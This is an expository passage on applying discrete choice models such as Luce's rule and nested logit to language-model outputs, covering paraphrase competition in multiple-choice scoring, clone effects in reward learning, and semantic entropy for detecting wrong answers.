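The menu is still very large. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens allow about 10^5,000 token sequences. Many of these spell the same text, but even with only lower-case letters and spaces, there are 27^1,000 (about 10^1,431) different texts of 1,000 characters.

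Gonczarowski and colleagues warn that results which rely on finiteness may depend on edge effects. For example, a cap turns the weights 1/n into a proper distribution, but the probability of "1" is 0.341 with a cap of ten and 0.069 with a cap of a million. The lowest utility similarly depends on the length limit the operator sets. Among 10^5,000 sequences, at least one must have a log-probability of about −11,500 or less, and doubling the length limit doubles that figure.

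For a tight model, the cap matters much less to the answers themselves. It cuts off longer replies but doesn't change the probability of any reply that ends before the limit, as long as the prompt and the next-token probabilities stay the same. If one reply in a thousand reaches the limit, raising the limit can affect only those replies. The infinite menu then approximates the finite one well, and it doesn't depend on an arbitrary number.

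The general test of random utility is impractical even when the set of options is finite. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings. Stoye notes that finitely many of the axiom's inequalities are enough for a finite set, but that finding them is in general computationally prohibitive. Researchers have to work with short menus anyway, and the extension to infinite sets is useful for these because it guarantees that no further axiom is necessary, however many new strings later menus introduce.

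Capping the length of replies doesn't solve the problem with paraphrases either. In the five-reply city model, "I'd go to Nice" has a probability of 0.15. At most six wordings can have that probability, since seven would add up to 1.05, but even a short length limit allows far more than six ways to recommend Nice.

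## What do paraphrases do to choice probabilities?

"Nice" and "I'd go to Nice" are different strings, but a traveller would take them as the same advice. Near-identical options cause problems for Luce's rule wherever they occur. Debreu pointed this out in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and economists usually illustrate his objection with an example about buses.

### Two buses and a train

*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) describes a traveller who can take a yellow bus, a red bus or a train. Offered any two, the traveller picks each with probability 1/2. Offered all three, the traveller picks the train more often than either bus. In the extreme case, which Blavatskyy (2023) describes with a car in place of the train, adding a second bus halves the probability of the first and leaves the car's unchanged. For the traveller, the train would keep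 its probability of 1/2 and each bus would get 1/4.

No Luce rule fits these choices. Even choices between every pair require equal weights, which give each option a probability of 1/3 when all three are available. Adjusting the weights slightly doesn't help, because any weights that make every pair nearly even also make the three-way choice nearly even.

In the random utility version of Luce's rule, each bus gets an independent Gumbel draw, so two buses have two chances to beat the train. If the traveller doesn't care about colour, both buses should share one draw, so that the second bus adds no extra chance.

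### From strings to cities

In the five-reply city model, "Lyon" has a probability of 0.30 and "Nice" has 0.20. Conditioning on these two strings gives Lyon 60% and Nice 40%. But the model also writes "I'd go to Nice" with probability 0.15. Conditioning on every reply that recommends either city gives Nice 0.35/0.65, or about 54%, and Lyon about 46%.

More generally, suppose that strings follow Luce's rule with weights v(s), and that every menu contains whole meaning classes, so that it has either all the wordings of an answer or none. Let V(C) be the total weight of the strings in class C. The chance that the choice from a menu M falls in C is then

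P(C, M) = (sum of v(s) over all s in C) / (sum of v(t) over all t in M) = V(C) / (sum of V(D) over all classes D in M).

The last step only groups the strings in the denominator by class. Meaning classes therefore follow Luce's rule too, and the weight of a class is the sum of its strings' weights. This holds even for a class with infinitely many wordings, as long as the menu's total weight is finite.

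The result can fail if a menu includes only some of the paraphrases in a class. With "Lyon", "Nice" and "I'd go to Nice" on the menu, the odds of Nice against Lyon are 0.35 to 0.30, or seven to six. Without "I'd go to Nice", they are 0.20 to 0.30, or two to three. The odds between the strings "Nice" and "Lyon" are the same on both menus, so IIA holds for strings even though it fails for cities.

By contrast, Debreu's traveller obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) for kinds of transport but not for individual vehicles. The odds of taking a bus rather than the train stay at one to one however many buses there are, but the odds of the yellow bus against the train fall when a red bus is added. If every option has a positive probability, no chooser can obey IIA for both strings and meanings on menus that leave out some wordings. Under Luce's rule for strings, removing one of a meaning's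 several wordings reduces that meaning's total weight and so lowers its odds against every other meaning, which IIA for meanings forbids.

A language model could behave either way, depending on how the researcher shortens the menu. Masking the token "I'd" in the city model leaves the other logits unchanged, so "Lyon" still beats "Nice" by 60 to 40. A prompt that asks for only the city's name might instead lead the model to say "Nice" whenever it would have said "I'd go to Nice". "Nice" would then have a probability of 0.35 and beat "Lyon".

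### Surface form competition

Researchers found the same problem when they gave language models multiple-choice tests. A common way to score such a test is to show the model only the question, compute the probability of each listed answer as a continuation, and count the most likely answer as the model's choice. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, argued that this method underestimates what models know, because strings that express the same idea compete for a limited amount of probability.

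In one of the researchers' examples, a model must choose what a human should use to submerge himself in water: a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. The model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not on the list, and leave little for "whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when the researchers replace "USA" with "U.S. of A."

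Their correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt:

score(y) = P(y given the question) / P(y given the generic prompt).

The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between question and answer. For the text "The bar closed because", the generic prompt is "because". An unusual wording has a low probability after both the full text and the generic prompt, so dividing the first probability by the second removes much of its disadvantage.

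Suppose a wording has the same share s of the probability of its meaning class C after the question and after the generic prompt. Its probabilities are then s × P(C given the question) and s × P(C given the generic prompt), so s cancels exactly in their ratio. The ratio is the factor by which the question raised the class's probability, not the class's probability itself. If a question raises Lille from 0.02 to 0.10 and leaves Nice at 0.35, the PMI score favours Lille by five to one, although the model is more than three times as likely to recommend Nice. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, that an answer that suits many questions gets an artificially low score.

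Holtzman and colleagues tested the PMI correction on eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. It scored best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the model. For the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on another science test, ARC-Easy, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

"Surface Form Competition" tests whether competition between wordings was the cause by reordering COPA, a dataset of causes and effects. The model reads one of the listed options first and then scores a fixed sentence, which is the same for every option, so different wordings can't compete for probability. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20 as reasons for the bar closing. In the new order, the fixed sentence had a log-probability of about −12 after either reason.

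The accuracy figures only weakly support Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition is the main reason plain probabilities do badly. The rearrangement raised the accuracy of plain probability scoring for four of the eight models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three. The largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while PMI in the original order reached 89.2%.

### Does moving probability onto the listed answers help?

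Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to limit how much competition there can be without knowing every synonym. They define competition as the total probability of the listed answers' meaning classes minus the probability of the listed strings themselves. Since the classes together can't have a probability above one,

competition ≤ 1 − (total probability of the listed strings).

Competition can't change the winner if the unlisted probability is smaller than the gap between the two likeliest listed answers. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to other words for a puddle, that meaning would total only 0.45. In the city model, "Lyon" and "Nice" leave 0.50 unlisted and differ by only 0.10, so the condition isn't met.

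They tested six models on 2,140 questions from three datasets: OpenbookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Three of the models (OPT 30B and the GPT-3 models curie and davinci) were trained only to predict the next token. The other three (FLAN-T5, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003) had further training. Each prompt contained zero to eight worked examples and gave the question alone, with the options in a sentence, or with lettered options.

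On MMLU, without worked examples, listing the options raised their average total probability from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised this total by only 3 more percentage points, but raised accuracy by about 12 points. For instruction-tuned models given the listed options and two worked examples, competition from paraphrases could have affected at most 5% of the answers in any dataset.

As the probability of the listed answers rose, accuracy tended to fall for curie and OPT 30B (rank correlations between −0.42 and −0.91) and to rise for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 (correlations of at least 0.86). The other two models had positive correlations on two datasets and negative ones on CommonsenseQA. PMI scoring improved accuracy whenever the prompt left out the options, but it generally lowered the best accuracy of FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003.

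These results don't prove that competition was harmless when the prompt contained only the question. Listing the options removes most of the competition, but it also changes the prompt, as it did in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments. For curie and OPT 30B, the unfamiliar format may have hurt more than the reduced competition helped. The experiment does rule out using the total probability of the listed answers as a general sign that a model ranks them well.

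### Scoring several wordings

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured the effect of wording more directly. They trained English and Spanish models on the same documents, machine-translated for the Spanish models, so the models should have roughly the same knowledge. They then had another model write up to five paraphrases of every listed answer and scored each answer by its most likely wording.

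Replacing only the correct answers with their most likely paraphrases raised the English models' accuracy on the ARC science questions by about 8 to 14 points, and replacing only the wrong answers lowered it by about 12 or 13. When Janeiro and colleagues paraphrased all the answers, the gap between the English and Spanish models mostly shrank, but the result depended on how they combined the wordings. The table gives the English models' lead on ARC in percentage points.

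| Model size (parameters) | Original wording | Mean log-probability | Likeliest wording | Sum of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.30 | 4.84 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion | 1.88 | 5.97 | 0.51 | 1.37 |
| 8 billion | 0.80 | 4.10 | 0.50 | 1.11 |

Using the most likely wording gave the smallest gaps, but summing gave slightly higher English accuracy at every model size. Neither method always beat the original wording. On HellaSwag, where models choose how a passage continues, using the most likely wording lowered the smallest English model's accuracy from 44.4% to 41.3%. Janeiro and colleagues suggest that on ARC-Easy, the English model had benefited from awkwardly written wrong answers, which were easy to reject.

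Taking the likeliest wording also doesn't fix the reversal in the city model. Lyon's best wording has probability 0.30 and Nice's has 0.20, so Lyon still ranks first. Janeiro and colleagues chose this rule to test whether a model has learned a fact in any form. To find the city a model recommends most often, we need to sum the probabilities of each city's wordings, and a sum over six wordings may miss much of the class.

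Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, avoided competition between answers by training models that read text from right to left and could score the question given the answer. These models did better than ordinary models on four of eleven tests and worse on seven. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 31.7% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and fell from 71.6% to 49.2% on HellaSwag. Reading backwards also changes what a model learns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition, but it does show that removing competition doesn't guarantee better answers.

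### Nested logit

Summing over meaning classes treats any two answers as either fully interchangeable or unrelated. It also requires knowing every wording in a class. Researchers can avoid listing the wordings by sampling answers and grouping them automatically, as they do for semantic entropy. But the sum describes only the menu they sampled from, so it doesn't determine how often the model would recommend Nice if one of the wordings were unavailable.

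Nested logit, a standard model in economics, does make such a prediction. The researcher sorts the options into groups called nests. If option j has utility Y(j), the weight of a nest is

(sum of exp(Y(j)/λ) over all j in the nest)^λ,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The chooser picks a nest in proportion to these weights and then picks an option j inside it in proportion to exp(Y(j)/λ). The course slides *Generalized Extreme Value Models* also allow each nest a utility of its own.

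λ determines how much a duplicate adds. As the software guide *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* explains, 1 − λ measures the correlation between the random utilities inside a nest. At λ = 1 the utilities are independent, and the model reduces to Luce's rule. As λ approaches zero, they become perfectly correlated. If the train and both buses have a utility of zero, the buses form a nest of weight 2^λ, and the train's probability is 1/(1 + 2^λ). This probability rises from 1/3 at λ = 1 to 0.41 at λ = 0.5, and approaches Debreu's 1/2 as λ approaches zero.

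If the two wordings of Nice share one nest, every positive λ can reproduce the free probabilities exactly with suitable utilities, so we can't infer λ from free answers to one prompt. The predictions depend on λ once "I'd go to Nice" is removed from the menu. "Nice" accounts for 4/7 of the sum inside the brackets, so the nest's weight falls from 0.35 to 0.35 × (4/7)^λ, while Lyon's stays at 0.30.

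| λ | "Lyon" from {"Lyon", "Nice"} | "Nice" from {"Lyon", "Nice"} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Near 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The 60-to-40 and 46-to-54 splits are thus the two ends of one scale, and Nice becomes the more likely choice when λ falls below about 0.28. A researcher could estimate λ by asking for only the city's name, as long as the new prompt doesn't also change how attractive the cities are.

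Nested logit assumes that the researcher already knows which answers belong together. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) shows how to infer this from choices, by counting two options as similar if the odds between them are the same in every menu. In the city model with λ below 1, "Nice" and "I'd go to Nice" pass this test. But so do any two of "Lyon", "Paris" and "Lille", because none of them has another wording that could change the odds. Two answers can therefore be similar in this sense without saying the same thing.

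### The attribute rule

Gul and colleagues' alternative is the attribute rule, in which the chooser picks a feature before picking an option. Each attribute x has a value w(x), and each option s has a whole-number intensity η(x, s), which measures how strongly it has that attribute. From a menu A, the chooser picks one of the attributes present in proportion to their values, and then picks s with probability

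η(x, s) / (sum of η(x, t) over all t in A).

In one of their examples, a traveller chooses between a train and buses in three colours. The bus attribute has a value of 3 and the train attribute a value of 2. When only one bus is available, the traveller chooses the train with probability 0.4. With all three buses available, the probability for the train is still 0.4, and each bus has a probability of 0.2. Luce's rule, fitted to the pairwise choices, would give the train only 2/11, or about 0.18.

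In the city model, Lyon and Nice would have values of 0.30 and 0.35, and the two wordings of Nice would have intensities of 4 and 3. Removing one wording moves all of its probability to the other, as in nested logit with λ near zero.

An option can also have several attributes, which is useful for replies such as "Lyon or Nice". Suppose the two cities have equal values and every intensity is 1. If the menu contains "Lyon", "Nice" and "Lyon or Nice", the mixed reply gets half of each city's probability, or 1/2 in total, and the other two get 1/4 each. If "Nice" is removed, the mixed reply gets 3/4. Luce's rule can't match both figures, because odds of three to one over each single city would give the mixed reply 3/5 when all three are available. Sorting the replies into separate meaning classes can't represent this overlap.

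Gul and colleagues define two options as duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes the probabilities of the rest. They don't assume that physically similar options are duplicates, so buses of different colours can be duplicates for one traveller but not for another who cares about colour. They prove that choices from a sufficiently rich collection of options determine the attributes and, up to a common scale, their values, but a few prompts would not be enough. The rule also covers only finite menus. If there were infinitely many wordings, each with a whole-number intensity of at least 1, their total intensity would be infinite.

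### Near-duplicates in reward learning

Paraphrases also affect chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a program fits a reward r to each answer so that the chance of preferring a to b is close to e^r(a)/(e^r(a) + e^r(b)), which is Luce's rule for pairs. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a near-copy of an answer can substantially change the fitted rewards.

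The standard method ranks answers by how often they win on average against the others in the dataset. Suppose 60% of people prefer Nice to Lyon, 70% prefer Lyon to Lille, and 55% prefer Lille to Nice. Lyon's average win rate is (0.40 + 0.70)/2 = 0.55, and Nice's is (0.60 + 0.45)/2 = 0.525, so Lyon gets the higher reward. Now add a second wording of Lyon that people like as much as the first. Each Lyon answer wins half the time against the other, so its average drops to 0.533. Nice gains another opponent that it usually beats, so its average rises to 0.55. Nice now gets the higher reward, even though nobody's preferences between the cities have changed.

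This is possible because people disagree. If everyone had the same rewards and chose by Luce's rule, a single set of rewards would fit all the comparisons, and the copy would make little difference.

Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to answers in crowded regions. They represent each answer as a point in space by using an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the text. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset, so near-copies split the weight of the region they share. If the two wordings of Lyon each had half of Lyon's original weight, Lyon would again have the higher reward.

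Procaccia and colleagues tried this on descriptions of Paris that emphasised food, art or romance, using a language model in place of human judges. Under the standard method, romance had the highest average reward before they added near-copies, and art had the highest afterwards. Under the weighted method, the rewards barely changed. This is one constructed case, and they say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), who include Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, add that the guarantee depends on the chosen embedding, distance measure and space of possible answers.

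### Answers that are only partly alike

Paraphrases are rarely as interchangeable as two buses that differ only in colour. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that they usually carry slightly different information, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a language model to give them similar probabilities. For example, "Nice" and "Nice, but only in winter" recommend the same city, but a traveller planning an August holiday would act on them differently.

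The four methods treat "Nice" and "Nice, but only in winter" differently. Summing over classes requires deciding whether the replies are the same, which depends on what the question was for. Nested logit can put them in one nest with a λ between 0 and 1, but that λ then applies to every pair in the nest, including "Nice" and "I'd go to Nice". The attribute rule can give both replies the attribute of recommending Nice and give the longer one an extra attribute for winter travel. An embedding places them some distance apart, and if it mostly reflects vocabulary, "Nice, but only in winter" may be closer to "Lille, but only in winter" than to "Nice".

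## How does semantic entropy group strings by meaning?

The wordings of an answer are hard to add up when nobody can list them in advance. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) instead samples several answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. To help identify when a language model's answer is unreliable, its measure, semantic entropy, counts variation in meaning and ignores variation in wording. A model that names a different capital of France each time is probably guessing, but alternating between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is no sign of guessing.

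Entropy measures how evenly a distribution divides its probability among the possible outcomes. If outcome i has probability p(i), the entropy is

H = −(sum of p(i) × log p(i) over all i).

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability. With K outcomes, it is highest, at log K, when all are equally likely. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

For semantic entropy, the outcomes are meaning classes:

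P(C) = sum of P(s) over all strings s in class C,

SE = −(sum of P(C) × log P(C) over all classes C).

In the five-reply city model, the strings have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and their entropy is about 1.54 nats. Putting the two replies that recommend Nice into one class gives probabilities of 0.30 for Lyon, 0.25 for Paris, 0.35 for Nice and 0.10 for Lille, so the semantic entropy is about 1.31 nats.

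The difference of 0.24 nats comes from the choice between "Nice" and "I'd go to Nice". When the model recommends Nice, it uses these wordings with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7, which have an entropy of 0.68 nats. It recommends Nice with probability 0.35, so the choice of wording adds 0.35 × 0.68 = 0.24 nats. In general, string entropy equals semantic entropy plus the average entropy of the wording within a class, so grouping by meaning can lower the entropy but never raise it.

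### From samples to classes

In practice, the program works from a sample:

1. It samples several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. It puts the first answer in a class of its own.
3. It compares each later answer with the first member of every existing class.
4. If the two answers entail each other, the new answer joins that class. If it matches no class, it starts a new one.
5. The program estimates the probability of each class and computes the entropy.

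One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two strings belong in the same class only if each entails the other. "Nice, but only in winter" arguably entails "Nice", but "Nice" does not entail the restriction to winter, so these two replies would end up in separate classes.

The test includes the question because some answers are not statements without it. "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues attached the question to both answers before passing them to DeBERTa, a fairly small language model that other researchers had trained to recognise entailment.

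The procedure is greedy, meaning that the program never moves an answer to another class once it has assigned it. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions. If the entailment model makes mistakes, the classes can depend on the order of the answers.

Suppose ten samples from the city model contain "Lyon" three times, "Paris", "Nice" and "I'd go to Nice" twice each, and "Lille" once. The program groups them into four classes, with three answers for Lyon, two for Paris, four for Nice and one for Lille. If it uses each class's share of the samples as its probability, the semantic entropy is 1.28 nats, close to the true value of 1.31.

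### Counts, string probabilities and length normalisation

Counting is only one way to estimate the class probabilities. If the model's token probabilities are available, the program can add up the probabilities of the distinct strings it found in each class and rescale the totals to sum to one. It can also apply length normalisation first, which replaces a string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

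length-normalised value of s = P(s)^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens in s.

The table shows the value each version approaches in the city model as the sample grows. It treats each word as one token and leaves out the end-of-sequence token.

| Version | Lyon | Paris | Nice | Lille | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.31 |
| String probabilities | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1.31 |
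| String probabilities, added again at every draw | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Length-normalised values | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 1.13 |

Only the first two versions recover the true class distribution. The third, an easy programming mistake, in effect squares the string probabilities, because a string that is twice as likely turns up twice as often and also adds twice as much each time. In this model, that is equivalent to halving the temperature.

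Length normalisation changes the distribution by favouring longer strings. "I'd go to Nice" has four tokens and a probability of 0.15, so its length-normalised value is 0.15^(1/4), or about 0.62. The values for all five replies add up to 1.47. After they are rescaled to total one, Nice still gets more than half. Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalisation as assuming that longer answers are not, on average, more uncertain than shorter ones, and they acknowledge that the method has little theoretical justification.

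With small samples, counts and string probabilities can also give very different results. Suppose a model generates "Lyon" with probability 0.30 and each of a hundred wordings of the answer Nice with probability 0.007. Ten samples might contain "Lyon" three times and seven different wordings of Nice. Counting gives Nice 70%, which is correct. The string probabilities add up to 0.30 for Lyon and only 0.049 for Nice, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives Nice 14%. This is too low because the sum leaves out the 93 wordings of Nice that weren't sampled. Getting the shares right from string probabilities would require a sample that covers nearly all the probability, which is rarely practical for sentence-length answers.

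Counts avoid this problem because, if the program groups the answers correctly, a class's expected share of the sample equals its probability at any sample size. The entropy computed from those shares still tends to be too low, partly because small samples miss rare meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirm this in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. The error shrinks as the sample grows. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, proves that a count-based version converges to the true class entropy even if the equivalence test makes random errors, under certain assumptions about those errors and the number of classes.

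String probabilities can still improve on counts if they serve as lower limits on class probabilities. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) start with a range of possible class distributions and update the plausibility of each one from the counts. They then rule out every distribution that gives a class less than the combined probability of the distinct strings already found in it. After "Lyon" is sampled once, for example, the Lyon class must have a probability of at least 0.30. On average, this approach needed 59% as many samples as the earlier estimators to detect wrong answers equally well.

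### An error in the original formula

Entropy is the average of −log P(C), with each class counted in proportion to its probability. The formula that Kuhn and colleagues give for estimating it from a sample counts every class equally:

−(1/K) × (sum of log P(C) over the K distinct classes in the sample).

This is a biased estimator of semantic entropy, although Kuhn and colleagues describe it as unbiased. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their entropy is 0.33 nats, as Kuhn and colleagues report. Their formula instead gives (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.20, which is more than the maximum entropy of two classes, log 2 or 0.69.

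In the city model, the formula gives 1.49, above the maximum entropy of 1.39 for four classes. If the class probabilities sum to one, the result is never below the maximum for K classes, log K, and equals it only when all the classes are equally likely. Larger samples can increase the error because they can include rare answers. A fifth city with a probability of one in a million would hardly change the entropy, but it would raise the formula's result from 1.49 to about 3.95.

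Averaging over all the samples instead of over the distinct classes would fix the weighting, because Nice would then count four times in the ten-reply example and Lille once. But this average still requires the probability of each class, which is unknown. In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) reject this approach for a different reason, that classes cannot be sampled directly. That objection seems mistaken, because sampling a string and identifying its class is a way of sampling a class. Their own solution is sound, however. They estimate the class probabilities from counts and then compute the entropy of those estimates. In their experiments, this detected wrong answers better than the version Kuhn and colleagues had used.

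*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also weights each class by its estimated probability, which removes the error. The main version uses length-normalised values, and a second version uses counts for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The paper states that the count version converges to the main one as the number of samples grows. This is true for ordinary string probabilities but not for length-normalised values, as the results of 1.31 and 1.13 for the city model show.

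### How well does it detect wrong answers?

Researchers usually judge such measures by a statistic called AUROC. If we pick at random one question that the model answered wrongly and one that it answered correctly, AUROC is the probability that the measure is higher for the wrong answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory, and about 8,000 from CoQA, which come with a passage containing the answer. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

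| Measure | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Length-normalised string entropy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of meaning classes | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy slightly outperformed string entropy. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained an average of 3.89 meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. This difference helps explain how a faulty formula could do well. AUROC depends only on how a measure ranks the questions, and a formula whose values are too high whenever there are many classes may still rank the questions sensibly.

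In a broader 2024 study in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, Wikipedia facts, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. The models answered in full sentences and were given no supporting text. For each question, the researchers took ten samples at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1 to judge whether the model was right. They used GPT-3.5 to test for entailment between answers.

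| Measure | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Length-normalised string entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true when given its other sampled answers. Embedding regression trains a simple classifier to predict mistakes from the model's internal state. The count version of semantic entropy did about as well as the main version.

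Farquhar and colleagues also applied the count version to biographies of 21 people that GPT-4 had written. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims rather than sampling whole paragraphs again, which would not have worked because one version might begin with a person's family and another with their career. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. Claims whose answers varied in meaning were more likely to be false, and the method had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was true.

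### Kernel language entropy

Semantic entropy treats "Nice" and "Nice, but only in winter" as either the same answer or as different as Nice and Lille. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, use degrees of similarity instead. They put the similarities between all pairs of sampled answers into a matrix, called a kernel. It must be symmetric, have no negative eigenvalues, and have diagonal entries that add up to one. Its eigenvalues λ(i) then also add up to one, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula:

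KLE = −(sum of λ(i) × log λ(i) over all i).

This is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for quantum systems.

For two equally common answers with similarity s, between 0 and 1, the matrix has 1/2 in both diagonal positions and s/2 in the other two. Its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. For unrelated answers, s is 0, both eigenvalues are 1/2, and the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. For identical answers, s is 1 and the entropy is zero. If "Nice" and "Nice, but only in winter" have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33.

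Ordinary semantic entropy is a special case of kernel entropy. If a class has probability p and contains m of the sampled strings, the matrix entry for each pair of strings in that class is p/m, and entries for strings in different classes are zero. Each class then forms a separate block whose only nonzero eigenvalue is p. In the city model, the two wordings of Nice form a block filled with 0.175, whose eigenvalues are 0.35 and zero. The eigenvalues of the whole matrix are therefore the class probabilities and some zeros, so the kernel entropy is 1.31 nats, as before.

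Nikitin and colleagues build a network in which each sampled answer is a point. An entailment model compares every pair of answers in both directions, and each direction adds 1 to the strength of their link for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral result and 0 for a contradiction. The heat kernel then computes similarities as if heat spread along the links for a time t, so the entropy depends on t as well as on the answers. At t = 0 no heat has moved, so all N answers count as unrelated and the entropy is log N. If the network is connected, the entropy falls towards zero as t grows, because the kernel treats the answers as more and more alike.

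Nikitin and colleagues compared the methods on 60 combinations of models and datasets, and the heat kernel did best overall. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.87 on life-science questions. But with Falcon 40B on Google search questions, semantic entropy scored higher, at 0.78 compared with 0.76 for the kernel.

Kernel language entropy has a drawback for a study of choice because it yields a single number for the whole sample, without the probability of each answer that Luce's axiom needs. In the two-answer example, the eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 belong to two mixtures of "Nice" and "Nice, but only in winter", not to the individual answers. The answers reinforce each other in one mixture and cancel out in the other.

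### How does it compare with newer methods?

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (September 2026) suggests that deciding which answers match is now a bigger problem than computing the entropy. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi tested three language models and three models that also accept images, each on three datasets, with 20 samples per question. They ran each method first with its usual similarity test and then with an encoder they had trained to recognise whether two answers state the same fact.

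| Method | AUROC with the usual test | AUROC with the trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Semantic entropy from counts | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy (heat kernel) | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Entropy from cosine similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |

On TriviaQA, the new encoder raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.577 to 0.840. It also reduced the heat kernel's average lead over semantic entropy from 0.067 to 0.030, so part of the kernel's advantage may have come from being less sensitive to an unreliable test.

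The 2026 comparison used mostly different models and datasets from the *Nature* study, and a much smaller model to test for entailment, so the drop from 0.790 to 0.610 doesn't mean that semantic entropy has stopped working. All six models in the comparison have at most about 8 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for the largest current models.

Simpler measures are also competitive. McCabe and colleagues compared ten methods that used ten samples per question. Among the methods that don't need token probabilities, two estimates of how many meanings a model could produce ranked above all but one of the others.

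Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that sampling requires. The method of Aichberger and colleagues looks for words whose replacement would change an answer's meaning, generates alternative answers from those points, and corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's internal state during a single answer to predict whether semantic entropy is high. These probes are less accurate than sampling, but on new kinds of questions they detect mistakes better than probes trained directly on whether answers were right.

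### What carries over to choice?

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right mutation and sometimes a similar wrong one. The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said the most dangerous failures occur when a system does something bad but is confident and systematic.

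Aichberger and colleagues explain this limit by splitting a model's total uncertainty into semantic entropy and the average divergence between the model's class distribution and those of other models that could be the true one, given the data. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, semantic entropy is zero and the error can only appear in the divergence, which is very hard to estimate for a large model. *Kernel Token Contradiction*, a method from August 2026, is meant to isolate the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge by applying a related entropy to the candidate tokens and their meanings.

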